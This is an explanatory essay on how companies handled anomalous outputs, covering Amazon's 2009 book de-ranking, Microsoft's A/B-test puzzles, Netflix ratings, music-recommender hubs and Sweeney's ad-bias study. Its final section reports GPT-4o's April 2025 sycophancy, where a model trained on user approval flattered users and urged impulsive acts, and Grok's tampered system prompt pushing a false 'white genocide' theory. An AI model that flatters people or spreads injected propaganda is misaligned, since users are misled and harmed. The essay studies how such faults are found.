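Google's position in 2003 that its rankings were its own speech is hard to reconcile with its position in 2004 that they were nobody's opinion. Google could also intervene in its rankings, despite what it sometimes said. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) quotes a representative who said that April that the company was "not able to make any manual changes". A few weeks earlier, Krane had told the Jewish Journal that Google did make changes where the law required them. The 2009 notice used the more careful wording that a ranking "relies heavily" on algorithms.

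Snopes offered a weaker version of the defence that holds up better. It argued that nearly every site offends somebody, so if Google removed one legal page because of a petition, it would face hundreds more petitions and have no principle for refusing them. Under this defence, Google's rankings can contain opinions as long as Google applies the same rules to every site and sets them before looking at who will gain. Google's treatment of Search King fits this defence, because its guidelines banned link farms for everyone.

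The argument was harder to make for Google News, because Google itself approved the sources. Google removed a neo-Nazi publication from the index after bloggers objected to it (Columbia Journalism Review).

Even the weaker version can be hard to check from outside. On 20 December 2016, eight days after its first report on the Holocaust query, Fortune found that Stormfront had dropped in the results and the United States Holocaust museum now ranked first. Google said it had made a systemic change and had not simply demoted individual sites. A user looking at the new results could not tell whether this was true. An adjustment for edge cases, like those the Google engineer Kim described, could be a better rule for all pages or a rule written with one page in mind.

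### Amazon's filter removes 57,310 books

Amazon had a system for suppressing a whole category of products, and it went wrong in April 2009. A product marked "adult" lost its sales rank, the number that shows how well it is selling, and disappeared from bestseller lists and the main search. This was meant to keep pornography away from customers who were not looking for it.

Over the Easter weekend, authors noticed that books without explicit content had lost their ranks. Mark Probst, who had written a gay western romance for teenagers, asked Amazon why. Customer service replied that the company excluded "adult" material from some searches and lists "in consideration of our entire customer base". Probst published the reply on his blog, and thousands of people discussed the subject on Twitter.

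The pattern looked like prejudice. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon de-ranks so-called adult books, including National Book Award winner* (2009) reported that *American Psycho*, a novel about a sadistic murderer, kept its rank, while *Unfriendly Fire*, a study of the American military's policy on gay soldiers, lost its rank. The children's book *Heather Has Two Mommies* and E. M. Forster's *Maurice* also lost theirs.

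The books that remained became more visible. Booksquare, a publishing blog, found that on Easter Sunday the top result for "homosexuality" was *A Parent's Guide to Preventing Homosexuality*. Days later, with many of the missing books restored, it was still in the top ten. The filter had removed the book's competitors, so it could rank highly without anyone at Amazon promoting it.

Amazon first called the problem a "glitch". It then said almost nothing for most of Monday before blaming "an embarrassing and ham-fisted cataloging error", according to *Amazon Says Error Removed Listings* (Rich, 2009). The error affected 57,310 books worldwide, in broad categories that included health, reproductive medicine and erotica. A spokesman did not reply when journalists asked what had caused the error, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon expands on book glitch*.

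The account most people now repeat came from an unnamed Amazon employee, who told the Seattle Post-Intelligencer that a colleague in France had filled in a field incorrectly, switching the adult flag from false to true for more than 50,000 items. Gizmodo's *Amazon Employee Blames the French For The AmazonFail Glitch* noted that the company would not confirm this.

Gawker's *Amazon.com Says 'Embarrassing' Error, Not Hacker, Censored 57,310 Gay Books* (2009) had a similar story from a former employee, who said somebody at Amazon France had confused "adult", the company's term for pornography, with "erotic" and "sexuality". The mistake was made in an editing tool that changed categories on every Amazon site at once, according to the former employee. Gawker also printed two rival theories. A source who admitted having no concrete evidence blamed a computer worm, and a hacker claimed responsibility,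 which Amazon denied.

Avi Rappoport, a search consultant, concluded in *Amazonfail* (Information Today, 2009) that Amazon had flagged categories, not individual books. She observed that often only the print edition or only the Kindle edition of a book disappeared from the search results, which would make sense if Kindle editions had separate categories. Flagging categories would also explain why a policy study disappeared while a violent novel, filed under general fiction, did not. Amazon said the damage was worldwide, which fits a tool shared by all its sites.

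A mistaken change to the category settings is therefore very likely. The part about a French employee comes from two anonymous sources, and the former employee may only have been repeating the same office gossip.

Neither version can account for the earlier cases. In February 2009 the memoirist Craig Seymour found that his book had lost its rank. Amazon told him the book was "classified as an Adult product", and restored the rank later that month. The novelist Francine Saint Marie had been asking for some time why the Kindle editions of her lesbian romances had no ranks. Amazon replied that the process was fully automated and that it could not change the result by hand.

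Saint Marie found the cause by experiment. She published books under new author names and saw them get a rank after a single sale. In March she deleted all her own titles and republished them as romances without the old tags. They had ranks within a day, and some became bestsellers. The filter had been catching the wrong books before the mistake in April, and Amazon's staff had treated the complaints as questions about a working policy. Gawker's source thought the customer service agent who replied to Probst had likewise mistaken a fault for the usual policy.

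The employee who spoke to the Seattle paper said that nearly everyone who worked with the catalogue had broken part of it at some point (Adweek). If so, the root cause was less the person who changed the field than a system that let one person hide tens of thousands of books without anyone else checking. The writer Clay Shirky, whom Rappoport quotes, took this view and thought the public had been too quick to assume malice. The technologist Mary Hodder countered that somebody had built assumptions about sex and sexuality into the categories, and that an accident had only exposed them. Both can be right, because a second check would have prevented the Easter incident but would not have helped Seymour or Saint Marie.

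### Disguising an output

The American retailer Target is a borderline case because its staff knew why the system produced the output that embarrassed the company. In a 2012 New York Times Magazine article, Charles Duhigg described how Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, used purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain supplements, to estimate whether a customer was pregnant. Target could then send her coupons for baby products before its competitors did.

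Managers at Target realised that women would be upset to learn that the shop had guessed they were pregnant. So Target mixed the baby coupons with unrelated ones. An advertisement for a lawnmower would appear beside one for nappies, making the selection look random. The model's predictions did not change, and Target kept using them.

Walmart told the public that its recommendations were random, apparently because nobody had yet discovered that they partly followed a manager's grouping. Target knew why it had chosen its coupons and made them look random to hide the reason. Only the Walmart case began with an unexplained output, but both companies left customers with a false idea of how they chose what to show them.

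Duhigg's article is famous for a different story. An angry father went to a Target shop near Minneapolis to complain that the company was sending baby coupons to his daughter, who was still at school. Some days later he apologised, because he had learned that she was pregnant. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation, and the article doesn't name the father or the daughter. Target said Duhigg's account of its work contained inaccuracies.

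Even if the story happened as described, it does not show that the model worked. Suppose Target had posted baby coupons to 10,000 teenage girls chosen at random, and 2 per cent of them were pregnant. Two hundred families could then have told the same story. To judge the model, we would need to know how many girls who were not pregnant also got the coupons.

Amazon later disguised the fact that it was suppressing products. Citizen Lab's *Banned Books* (2024) examined products on the American site that Amazon would not send to certain countries. Most of the restrictions on books affected the Middle East, and they covered subjects such as homosexuality, the occult and erotica. Amazon did this mainly to satisfy foreign governments, not to hide a puzzling result, but the study shows how much work it takes to detect a disguised filter.

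A customer in Saudi Arabia who looked at a restricted book might read that it was temporarily out of stock. To find out whether this was true, the researchers used a second page that lists only sellers who have the product and will ship it to the customer's country. Their program clicked every "Add to cart" button on that page. They counted the product as restricted if the page listed at least one seller and every click failed, both then and a week later. If no seller appeared, they could not tell suppression from a real shortage, so they left the product out.

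They found 17,050 restricted products this way. Some were plainly restricted by mistake, including books about breast cancer, Nietzsche's *The Gay Science* and rainbow-coloured Mentos sweets. A customer who read "out of stock" had no reason to report an error. *Banned Books* (Knockel, Dałek and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the research, found that a year after the researchers told Amazon, the company was using fewer misleading messages and had lifted many of the mistaken restrictions. The researchers could not prove that their report was the reason.

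### A quick end to the harm, and its price

The case for suppression is strongest when the output does harm every time somebody sees it. On the Thursday afternoon, Walmart's staff did not know why the King films were beside *Planet of the Apes*. Leaving the page up until they found out would have insulted more customers and revealed nothing new. Removing it didn't stop the investigation, since Cast had an explanation the next day.

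Walmart still had its own records, which helped. A company can take an output off its website and keep a copy of the page, the data behind it and the settings at the time, so its engineers lose nothing. Outsiders lose their evidence, as visitors to MetaFilter found, and this matters most when the company's explanation is incomplete or self-serving. Because Google left Jew Watch in its results, Bar-Ilan could study the links behind the ranking months later without asking Google for anything. Leaving it there also meant that people searching for "Jew" kept finding a hate site.

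Google's notice suggests an easy compromise, in which a company removes a result, says publicly that it has done so and gives the rule it applied. People who think the rule is wrong would still be dissatisfied, but they would know what rule to argue against. Amazon's adult policy caused so much suspicion partly because, as Rappoport found, the company had not published it anywhere on its site, so authors learned that the filter existed when it hid their books.

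Openness also doesn't stop embarrassment from drawing attention to the outputs that offend people, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of those a fault produces. The *Planet of the Apes* pairing may have been on Walmart's site for a year before it caused any trouble. The link between surfers and *Polar Express* was just as wrong and was a better clue to the fault in the groups, but it offended nobody, so the company had no reason to rush to remove it.

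## Investigations and audits that looked for the cause

Investigating why Walmart's website showed *Polar Express* beside a surfing documentary would have taken time, the list of films in each group, and a record of who had filled the groups. Unlike that investigation, an audit could have started before anybody noticed an odd pairing. If Walmart's staff had read the recommendations on 200 randomly chosen film pages, they might have found the pairing with the surfing documentary before a blogger found the one with the King films.

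Investigations and audits both depend on logs, which record what the system showed and what people did. An investigator usually also needs a way to rerun the system with one thing changed, to see whether the odd behaviour disappears. An auditor has no complaint to start from, so they must decide in advance what would count as wrong. Audits take staff time even when they find nothing, which makes them easy to cut.

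### Four puzzles at Microsoft

In their 2012 paper on puzzling experiments, Kohavi and colleagues explained four more results besides the Bing ranking bug.

In the first case, engineers added code that ran whenever a user clicked a search result. It slowed the page slightly, which normally puts people off, yet users seemed to click more. The increase came from how clicks were recorded, but the team could easily have concluded that people liked the new version. A web page reports a click by requesting a tiny image from the company's server. Chrome, Firefox and Safari often dropped this request when the user moved on to the next page, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of them. The delay gave more requests time to get through.

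Suppose Safari users click 1,000 times on each version. If the old version loses half the requests that record clicks and the new one loses 40 per cent, recorded clicks rise from 500 to 600 even though users clicked no more often. Internet Explorer kept sending the request after the user had left the page, so its figures would not change. The remedy was to compare browsers and distrust any rise that did not also appear in Internet Explorer.

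This remedy did not repair the logging. Microsoft had no control over its competitors' browsers, and making every page wait for the request annoyed users. Until March 2010, several Microsoft sites had done this, adding about 0.4 seconds to the average click.

The second puzzle arose when teams watched a new feature closely in its first few days. Suppose the feature has no effect, but by chance the first day's measured effect is −0.6 per cent. If the next three days measure exactly zero, the running average goes from −0.6 to −0.3, −0.2 and −0.15. The team sees a steady recovery and concludes that users are getting used to the feature. Kohavi and colleagues published a rising curve like this from a test in which both groups had seen the same thing.

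The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users. After one day of a 21-day test, it is √21, or about 4.6, times as wide as it will be at the end. Even if the feature has no effect, the first day's figure has a 67 per cent chance of falling outside the final margin. The remedy was to wait for more data and to teach teams what to expect. The Microsoft group admitted that they too had misread early trends several times. They could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect had reversed and become significant in the opposite direction because users had adjusted to a change.

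Waiting did not help with every metric, however. For sessions per user, which Bing relied on heavily, the margin of error hardly narrowed as a test went on. That was the third puzzle. The margin for a percentage change is roughly proportional to:

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

Running a test longer barely narrowed the margin of error for sessions per user. Engineers had expected it to narrow as the number of users grew, but the differences between users grew faster than the average did, perhaps because regular visitors kept adding sessions while new arrivals had only one or two. Suppose a test has a million users after one week, with a standard deviation equal to the mean, and two million after four weeks, with a standard deviation 1.4 times the mean. The margin, as a share of the mean, is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the mean and by the square root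 of the number of users. That ratio is 1 ÷ 1,000 after one week and 1.4 ÷ 1,414 after four, which is almost the same. In Bing's data it changed by less than 10 per cent over 31 days. To get a more precise answer, a team had to put more users into the test each day.

In the fourth puzzle, metrics moved in a test even though they had nothing to do with the change being tested. Many of these effects disappeared when the engineers repeated the test with more users. The cause was that Bing sorted its users into fixed groups and reused the groups across experiments. Users who had just had a bad experience in one experiment still behaved differently when the next began. After one 47-day test, the difference took about three weeks to fade. After a bug that had given users very poor service, the groups had not fully recovered in three months.

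Bing addressed this by reshuffling users before each experiment, so that those still affected by an earlier one were spread evenly between the two new groups. This meant that each test needed its own comparison group, whereas several tests could previously share one.

Kohavi and colleagues argued that the weeks or months several people spent on each puzzle were worthwhile, because a Bing experiment could easily affect annual revenue by millions of dollars and reversing one wrong decision could "fund a whole team of analysts". If each person cost $15,000 a month, a figure invented for illustration, four people working for three months would cost $180,000. The same causes also recurred in other experiments, so one explanation could correct many results.

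The paper doesn't show how often such investigations succeeded. Microsoft had many other surprising results, and the group chose these five because it had explained them and kept referring back to them.

### Twyman's law and A/A tests

Analysts have a rule of thumb, known as Twyman's law, that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It is named after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman.

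Engineers had reason to doubt a large gain because real ones are rare. Suppose that in 10,000 experiments only five changes really raise clicks by 10 per cent, while logging faults produce a false rise of that size in another 20. A 10 per cent rise is then four times as likely to be a fault as a real gain. But some large gains are real. Microsoft tested six designs for a box that helped people search for homes on its property site, and according to Kohavi and colleagues the winner raised revenue by almost 10 per cent.

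Engineers use A/A tests to check an experimentation system before they have a surprising result to explain. They split users into two groups, as in an A/B test, but show both groups the same thing. At the usual threshold for significance, about 5 per cent of these tests should show a difference by chance. If a company runs 1,000 of them and 150 show a difference instead of about 50, something is wrong with the way it assigns users, records their behaviour or calculates significance.

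The Microsoft group called A/A tests their most useful tool for finding faults and recommended running them continuously. Engineers could run them with less effort by reshuffling users into two new groups and comparing how their members had behaved in the days before the experiment. If the groups already differed noticeably, the engineers shuffled again.

A/A tests would have caught the effects carried over from earlier experiments, but not the lost clicks. If both groups see the same page at the same speed, both lose the same share of click requests, so the figures agree. The fault appears only when one version is slower than the other. A/A tests also can't show that a company has chosen the wrong metric.

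### The jump in Netflix's ratings

Unlike Microsoft's investigators, who could rerun an experiment or look up what had happened to a group of users, outside researchers often had only the data a company chose to publish. In the data Netflix released for its contest, the average rating jumps from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, the rise that Feuerverger and colleagues could not explain. Koren (2009) considered three possible causes in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*.

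There were three possible explanations for the rise in Netflix ratings. The first was that newer customers had less refined taste than the early ones, but Koren rejected this because ratings also rose among people who had been rating films since before 2003. The second was that Netflix had become better at leading people to films they would like. The third was that customers were rating everything more generously, perhaps because Netflix had changed the labels beside the stars. If five stars had once meant "superb movie" and now meant "loved it", people would give five stars more often.

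To compare the two remaining theories, Koren split his model's predictions into a baseline and a match between the person's tastes and the film. In the earlier example of Joe and *Titanic*, the baseline is 3.9 stars and the match takes away 0.5. The match part should rise if Netflix was choosing better films for people, and the baseline should rise if people were rating more generously. Koren found that the match part rose steadily from early 2004 and that the baseline jumped once at about the same time.

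Each theory therefore explained part of the rise. Koren concluded that something besides better matching had happened in early 2004, and that identifying it might require "extra information". In *Time effects in recommendations* (2009), a blog post about the paper, Linden mentioned only the theory that new features on the site had shown people more films they liked.

Even the split between the two parts may be imperfect. If Netflix stopped recommending a horror film to people who hate horror, the film's average rating would rise, and the model might record this as a change in the film's baseline.

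Koren had more success explaining why films got higher ratings as they aged. Either old films were better or people chose them more carefully. At first both parts of the prediction, the baseline and the match part, rose with a film's age, but Koren suspected that the 2004 jump was distorting the baseline. He counted a film's age from its first rating in the data, which begin at the end of 1999, so a film could reach an age of 1,500 days only after the jump. When he kept only the roughly 44 million ratings of films at least that old, the baseline stopped rising with age but the match part still rose. This suggests that people choose old films more carefully.

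He could test that theory because the data included the dates he needed. It did not include a history of Netflix's website, so he could not check whether the labels had changed.

Koren could predict ratings well without knowing the cause. His model, which allowed for changes in customers' tastes and rating habits over time, had a lower error with 10 factors (0.8971) than an ordinary latent factor model had with 200 factors (0.9009).

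### Songs that matched almost everything

Researchers who built their own music recommenders took years to explain one of their strangest results, even though they could rerun the systems as often as they liked. Aucouturier and Pachet (2004), in *Improving Timbre Similarity*, tested programs that compare songs by their overall sound. Each program cuts a recording into pieces lasting a few hundredths of a second and describes the sound of each piece with about 20 numbers. It then summarises how those numbers are distributed over the whole song and compares the summaries of different songs.

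They tried many versions of the program on 350 songs. However they adjusted it, only about 65 per cent of a song's closest matches came from the group of songs that really sounded like it. The mistakes were often very bad. The ten closest matches for a loud rock song by Jimi Hendrix included "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter", a calm folk song by Joni Mitchell. The program placed Mitchell's song in the top ten for 57 of the 350 songs, although the average song appeared in only ten lists.

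Aucouturier and Pachet called such songs hubs. Hubs resemble the Harry Potter books in Amazon's early recommendations, but popularity cannot explain them because the program used only the sound. Aucouturier and Pachet did not know the cause, but wondered whether their collection was too small and whether the program left out something about how people listen, such as the way a singer's voice stands out from the instruments.

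Later experiments ruled out some explanations. *A Scale-Free Distribution of False Positives* (2008) found that the false matches were still mostly the same songs, whichever song the program started from. *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content* (Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer, 2010) noted that different ways of summarising the sound produced very different hubs, so the cause could not lie in the songs alone. Recordings of city streets produced no hubs.

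Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, three computer scientists who were not studying music, explained the hubs in *Hubs in Space* (2010). They showed that hubs tend to appear whenever a program describes each item with many numbers and looks for the nearest items. A 2007 thesis on music retrieval had already attributed hubs to the large quantity of numbers, but had not explained how the numbers caused them.

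If people are scattered around a room, someone in the middle is closer than most to the average person, but people in a corner still have nearer neighbours. Three numbers describe each person's position. When it takes 100 numbers to describe each item, hardly any item has a near neighbour, and being slightly closer to the middle matters much more.

Suppose each of the 100 numbers is random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical item is then about √100 = 10 units from the centre. Two typical items lie in almost unrelated directions, so the distance between them is about:

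√(10² + 10²) = 14.1

About two thirds of all pairs are between 13 and 15 units apart. Now take an item that is only 8.6 units from the centre, which is true of roughly one item in fifty. Its usual distance from a typical item is:

√(8.6² + 10²) = 13.2

It is therefore almost one unit closer than usual to nearly everything, and the other distances are so similar that this puts it on a great many lists.

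Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions when the data follow a normal distribution. They also drew 10,000 points uniformly at random and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, this count was almost unrelated to a point's distance from the centre (a correlation of −0.02), but in 100 dimensions, points near the centre had far higher counts (−0.87).

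The 50 real data sets in the study also had more hubs when they had more dimensions, although the relationship was weaker. Most came from text, genetics and standard machine learning collections. None was a collection of songs, so the study offers a general mechanism for the Joni Mitchell result but not a direct test on the same music.

Engineers who understood the mechanism still had no easy fix. They could describe songs with fewer numbers, but might lose information that helped tell the songs apart. There was a similar trade-off in a system used by the public, the website FM4 Soundpark, run by an Austrian public radio station. It showed listeners five similar songs for each song they played. Flexer and colleagues recalculated these lists for all 7,665 songs in the site's early 2008 collection, using the site's own method, an alternative based on changes in loudness, and mixtures of the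 two.

| Method | Songs on at least one list | Most lists with the same song | Genre score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sound, used by the site | 65% | 419 | 48 |
| 60:40 mixture | 68% | 180 | 48 |
| Changes in loudness | 82% | 63 | 38 |

The genre score measures how well the genre labels of a song and its closest match agree. The loudness method made more songs reachable, but it scored only about two points better than always guessing the two most common genres.

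By another measure, the recommender was a success, as the average number of different songs downloaded each day doubled after its introduction. Nobody could have told from that figure that about a third of the collection could never be recommended. Flexer and colleagues found this by checking every recommendation list, which made their work an audit as much as an investigation. They also had logs of 432,808 plays over 134 days, but they could not use these to count the songs nobody had played, because there was no record of which songs artists had removed from the site in that time.

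Engineers can now make hubs less common. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for this, several of which adjust the distance between two items according to how close they are to everything else. *GICDM* (2026) still reports hubs in all the systems for turning images into lists of numbers that it examined. In the least affected case, a tenth of the images never appeared among the five nearest to any other image. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs can also supply irrelevant text to language models that look up documents before answering.

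### Google's raters and launch reviews

Google paid people to score its search results according to written guidelines, and engineers used the scores to judge proposed changes. If a change did well, they could try it on live users. They then took the evidence to a launch review, a meeting to decide whether to release the change. Together these checks worked as an ongoing audit, because the raters scored many queries that nobody had complained about.

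A sample of queries can easily miss a rare fault. Take a fault that affects one search in 100,000, and a random sample of 15,000 queries, the number in Nayak's example. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected query is:

1 − 0.99999^15,000 = 0.14, or 14 per cent

On a search engine with a billion searches a day, the same fault would affect 10,000 searches every day.

Launch reviews covered only changes that Google's engineers proposed, so they missed the Googlebombs, which came from people changing links on the web. Raters could score only on the criteria in their guidelines, as the content farms had shown.

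Some faults also cannot be seen by looking at one result at a time. A reviewer who sees an advertisement for public records beside a search for a person's name may reasonably judge it relevant. Someone has to compare the advertisements for many names to discover that the wording differs between Black and white people's names.

### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, became interested in search advertisements after she looked up her own name and saw one that read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" (Democracy Now!'s *Study Finds Racial Bias in Google Ad Results* (2013)). The advertiser was Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. She paid for its report and found that it had no arrest record for her. She also found that the names of some people called Jill brought up neutral advertisements, even though the company's database had arrest records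 for them.

Because these few cases could have been coincidence, Sweeney (2013) built a larger test in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. She took 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. She searched the web for real people with those names and collected 2,184 full names. Where she could find a photograph, it matched the race suggested by the name in 88 per cent of cases for the Black names and 96 per cent for the white ones.

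Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for each full name on google.com and on the news site reuters.com, which also showed advertisements supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's stored data before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the results, and she varied the time of day, the computer and the browser. The table shows the number of advertisements from Instant Checkmate.

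| Website | First name given mostly to | Advertisements | Suggesting an arrest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black babies | 488 | 291 | 60% |
| Reuters | White babies | 638 | 308 | 48% |
| Google | Black babies | 366 | 335 | 92% |
| Google | White babies | 66 | 53 | 80% |

A difference as large as the one on Reuters would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and one as large as that on Google less than once in 100. The gap on Google was even larger in how often the company's advertisements appeared at all. Black names made up 38 per cent of the sample but accounted for 85 per cent of the advertisements.

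The Reuters figures in the paper's table add up to 599 advertisements that mention arrest, but another passage gives 544. The difference of 55 is exactly the number of advertisements with one particular wording, which offered "Arrest Records", so the lower count probably left them out.

Sweeney could show the pattern but not its cause. Instant Checkmate told her that it had given Google the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, something in Google's system was choosing between the wordings. Course slides by Data Responsibly list three explanations she considered: the advertiser had targeted Black names, Google had built in a bias, or Google's program had learned a bias from people's clicks.

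The last of these can happen without any rule about race. Suppose an advertiser supplies two wordings, one that mentions an arrest and one that is neutral, and the program favours whichever gets more clicks for a given first name. If people who search for "Darnell" click on the arrest wording 3 times in 100 and on the neutral one twice, the program will gradually show the arrest wording more often for that name, and it will do the opposite for "Jill" if the click rates are reversed. The program then gets more clicks by reproducing its users' prejudice.

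Some exceptions fit this explanation better than they fit a deliberate rule. Dustin is a name given mostly to white babies, but 81 per cent of the Instant Checkmate advertisements shown for it on Reuters mentioned arrest. For Imani, a name given mostly to Black babies, 75 per cent were neutral. However, the advertiser could also have produced both figures by assigning the wording in some other way, and the figure for Imani rests on only eight advertisements.

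Google and Instant Checkmate both denied racial profiling. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* notes that the exact cause is hard to determine without more access to Google's advertising system than the company would allow. Google could have looked up which wordings the advertiser had supplied and how often people had clicked on each, but an outsider could see only the ad that appeared.

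Her test took one researcher about a month, much of it spent typing names by hand. Google could have made the same comparison from its own records, but only if someone there had thought to group the results by race. As a patch, she suggested that Google calculate how often each name drew negative advertisements and show fewer of them where the rate was too high.

### Which anomalies were worth explaining

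Before it investigates, a company can compare the expected benefit with the cost. Suppose a logging fault misleads 20 experiments a year, each wrong decision costs $50,000, and engineers have an even chance of finding the cause. The expected benefit in the first year is 20 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $500,000, which justifies an investigation that costs $180,000. If the fault misleads only one experiment a year, the expected benefit falls to $25,000, and the company would do better to discard the odd result.

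Microsoft's puzzles passed this test because they happened often, appeared in figures the company already collected, and affected decisions worth a great deal of money. The same was true of the flaw Amazon eventually found in its correction for popular items. By contrast, nobody needed to explain the errors on *Napoleon Dynamite* to win the Netflix Prize.

Walmart was a partial exception. The pairing that caused the outrage appeared on only one product's page, but the publicity was damaging enough to justify an investigation.

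This pattern comes from a skewed sample, because companies rarely publish failed investigations and have little reason to publish those that reveal an embarrassing fault. Engineers may have studied many expensive anomalies for months without success. Companies are less likely to have spent months on many rare and harmless ones.

The calculation also counts only costs to the company. Google earned money whenever somebody clicked on an "Arrested?" advertisement. If an employer saw the advertisement and turned down the person named in it, the harm to that person would not have appeared in Google's click figures.

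## How frontier labs have handled anomalous model behaviour

Frontier labs have published fairly detailed accounts of several cases from 2025 and 2026 in which their models behaved oddly. Labs build chatbots in stages, and engineers can correct such behaviour at each stage.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company can also give the finished model a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

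The system prompt is the obvious place for a patch because engineers can rewrite it within hours. To change what the model has learned, they have to train it again, and they can't look up which of its billions of parameters produce an unwanted behaviour.

The table lists the main cases by date. The third column gives the first thing the lab did after somebody noticed the behaviour.

| Case | Who noticed | First response | Time to find a cause | What the lab published |
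|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers, then users | Accepting what tested well | About a week, provisionally | Two explanations within days |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users | Searching for the cause | About a day | A statement and the system prompts |
| Worse answers from Claude, August 2025 | Users | Searching for the cause | About a month | A technical postmortem |
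| Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 | Users and an employee | Measuring the habit, then leaving it alone | Four months or more | An explanation, after the patch became public |
| Claude's actions on real websites, October 2026 | Anthropic | Suppression | Not stated | A general report that named no websites |

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

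Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. The existing tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI went with these results over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

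The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count those ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice has become worse. Bing's bug had similarly raised queries and revenue, although in that case the users were unhappy.

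OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. Its early view was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total, which is the flattering one if user feedback has enough weight.

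| Weight of main signal | Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a change shifts a tenth of the weight to user feedback, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one and the change passes its test, but combining two such changes makes the flattering answer score higher. Engineers would have to test the combined model for flattery to detect this, and OpenAI's tests of the combined model did not measure flattery.

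By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is also a patch, though a very broad one. The rollback removed the flattery without anyone having to know which change had caused it, along with whatever the update had improved.

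Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, welcomed the company's second explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He had criticised the first as "relatively thin". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and had picked out differences that might explain the flattery. A different prompt could have contributed, but OpenAI attributed the flattery to training.

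Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the behaviour contradicted the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, but OpenAI had not checked for sycophancy before the launch. The company promised to add tests for it, and to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

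### Unauthorised instructions for Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up "white genocide", a false theory about violence against white South Africans, in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

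xAI announced the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without permission at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. The new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change, but it didn't name the person responsible or publish the text.

The cause was probably easy to find because a system prompt is written in ordinary language. An engineer can compare today's version with yesterday's and see which sentence is new.

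Reversing the change fixed Grok's answers but didn't address how one person had been able to make it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The news site The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February. As with Amazon's missing books in 2009, the root cause was a system that let one employee make a far-reaching change without a second person's approval.

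xAI promised more checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders could now look for suspicious instructions themselves, as long as the published text matched the one in use. But a prompt can't explain behaviour that comes from training. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

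### Three faults behind worse answers from Claude

In August 2025 people began complaining that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the complaints at first seemed to reflect normal variation, but the company eventually found three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

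One of three faults sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality text more often than it should have. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a company notice that dates one of the faults to between 5 August and 4 September. That fault affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when the problem began to grow. InfoQ reported that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour.

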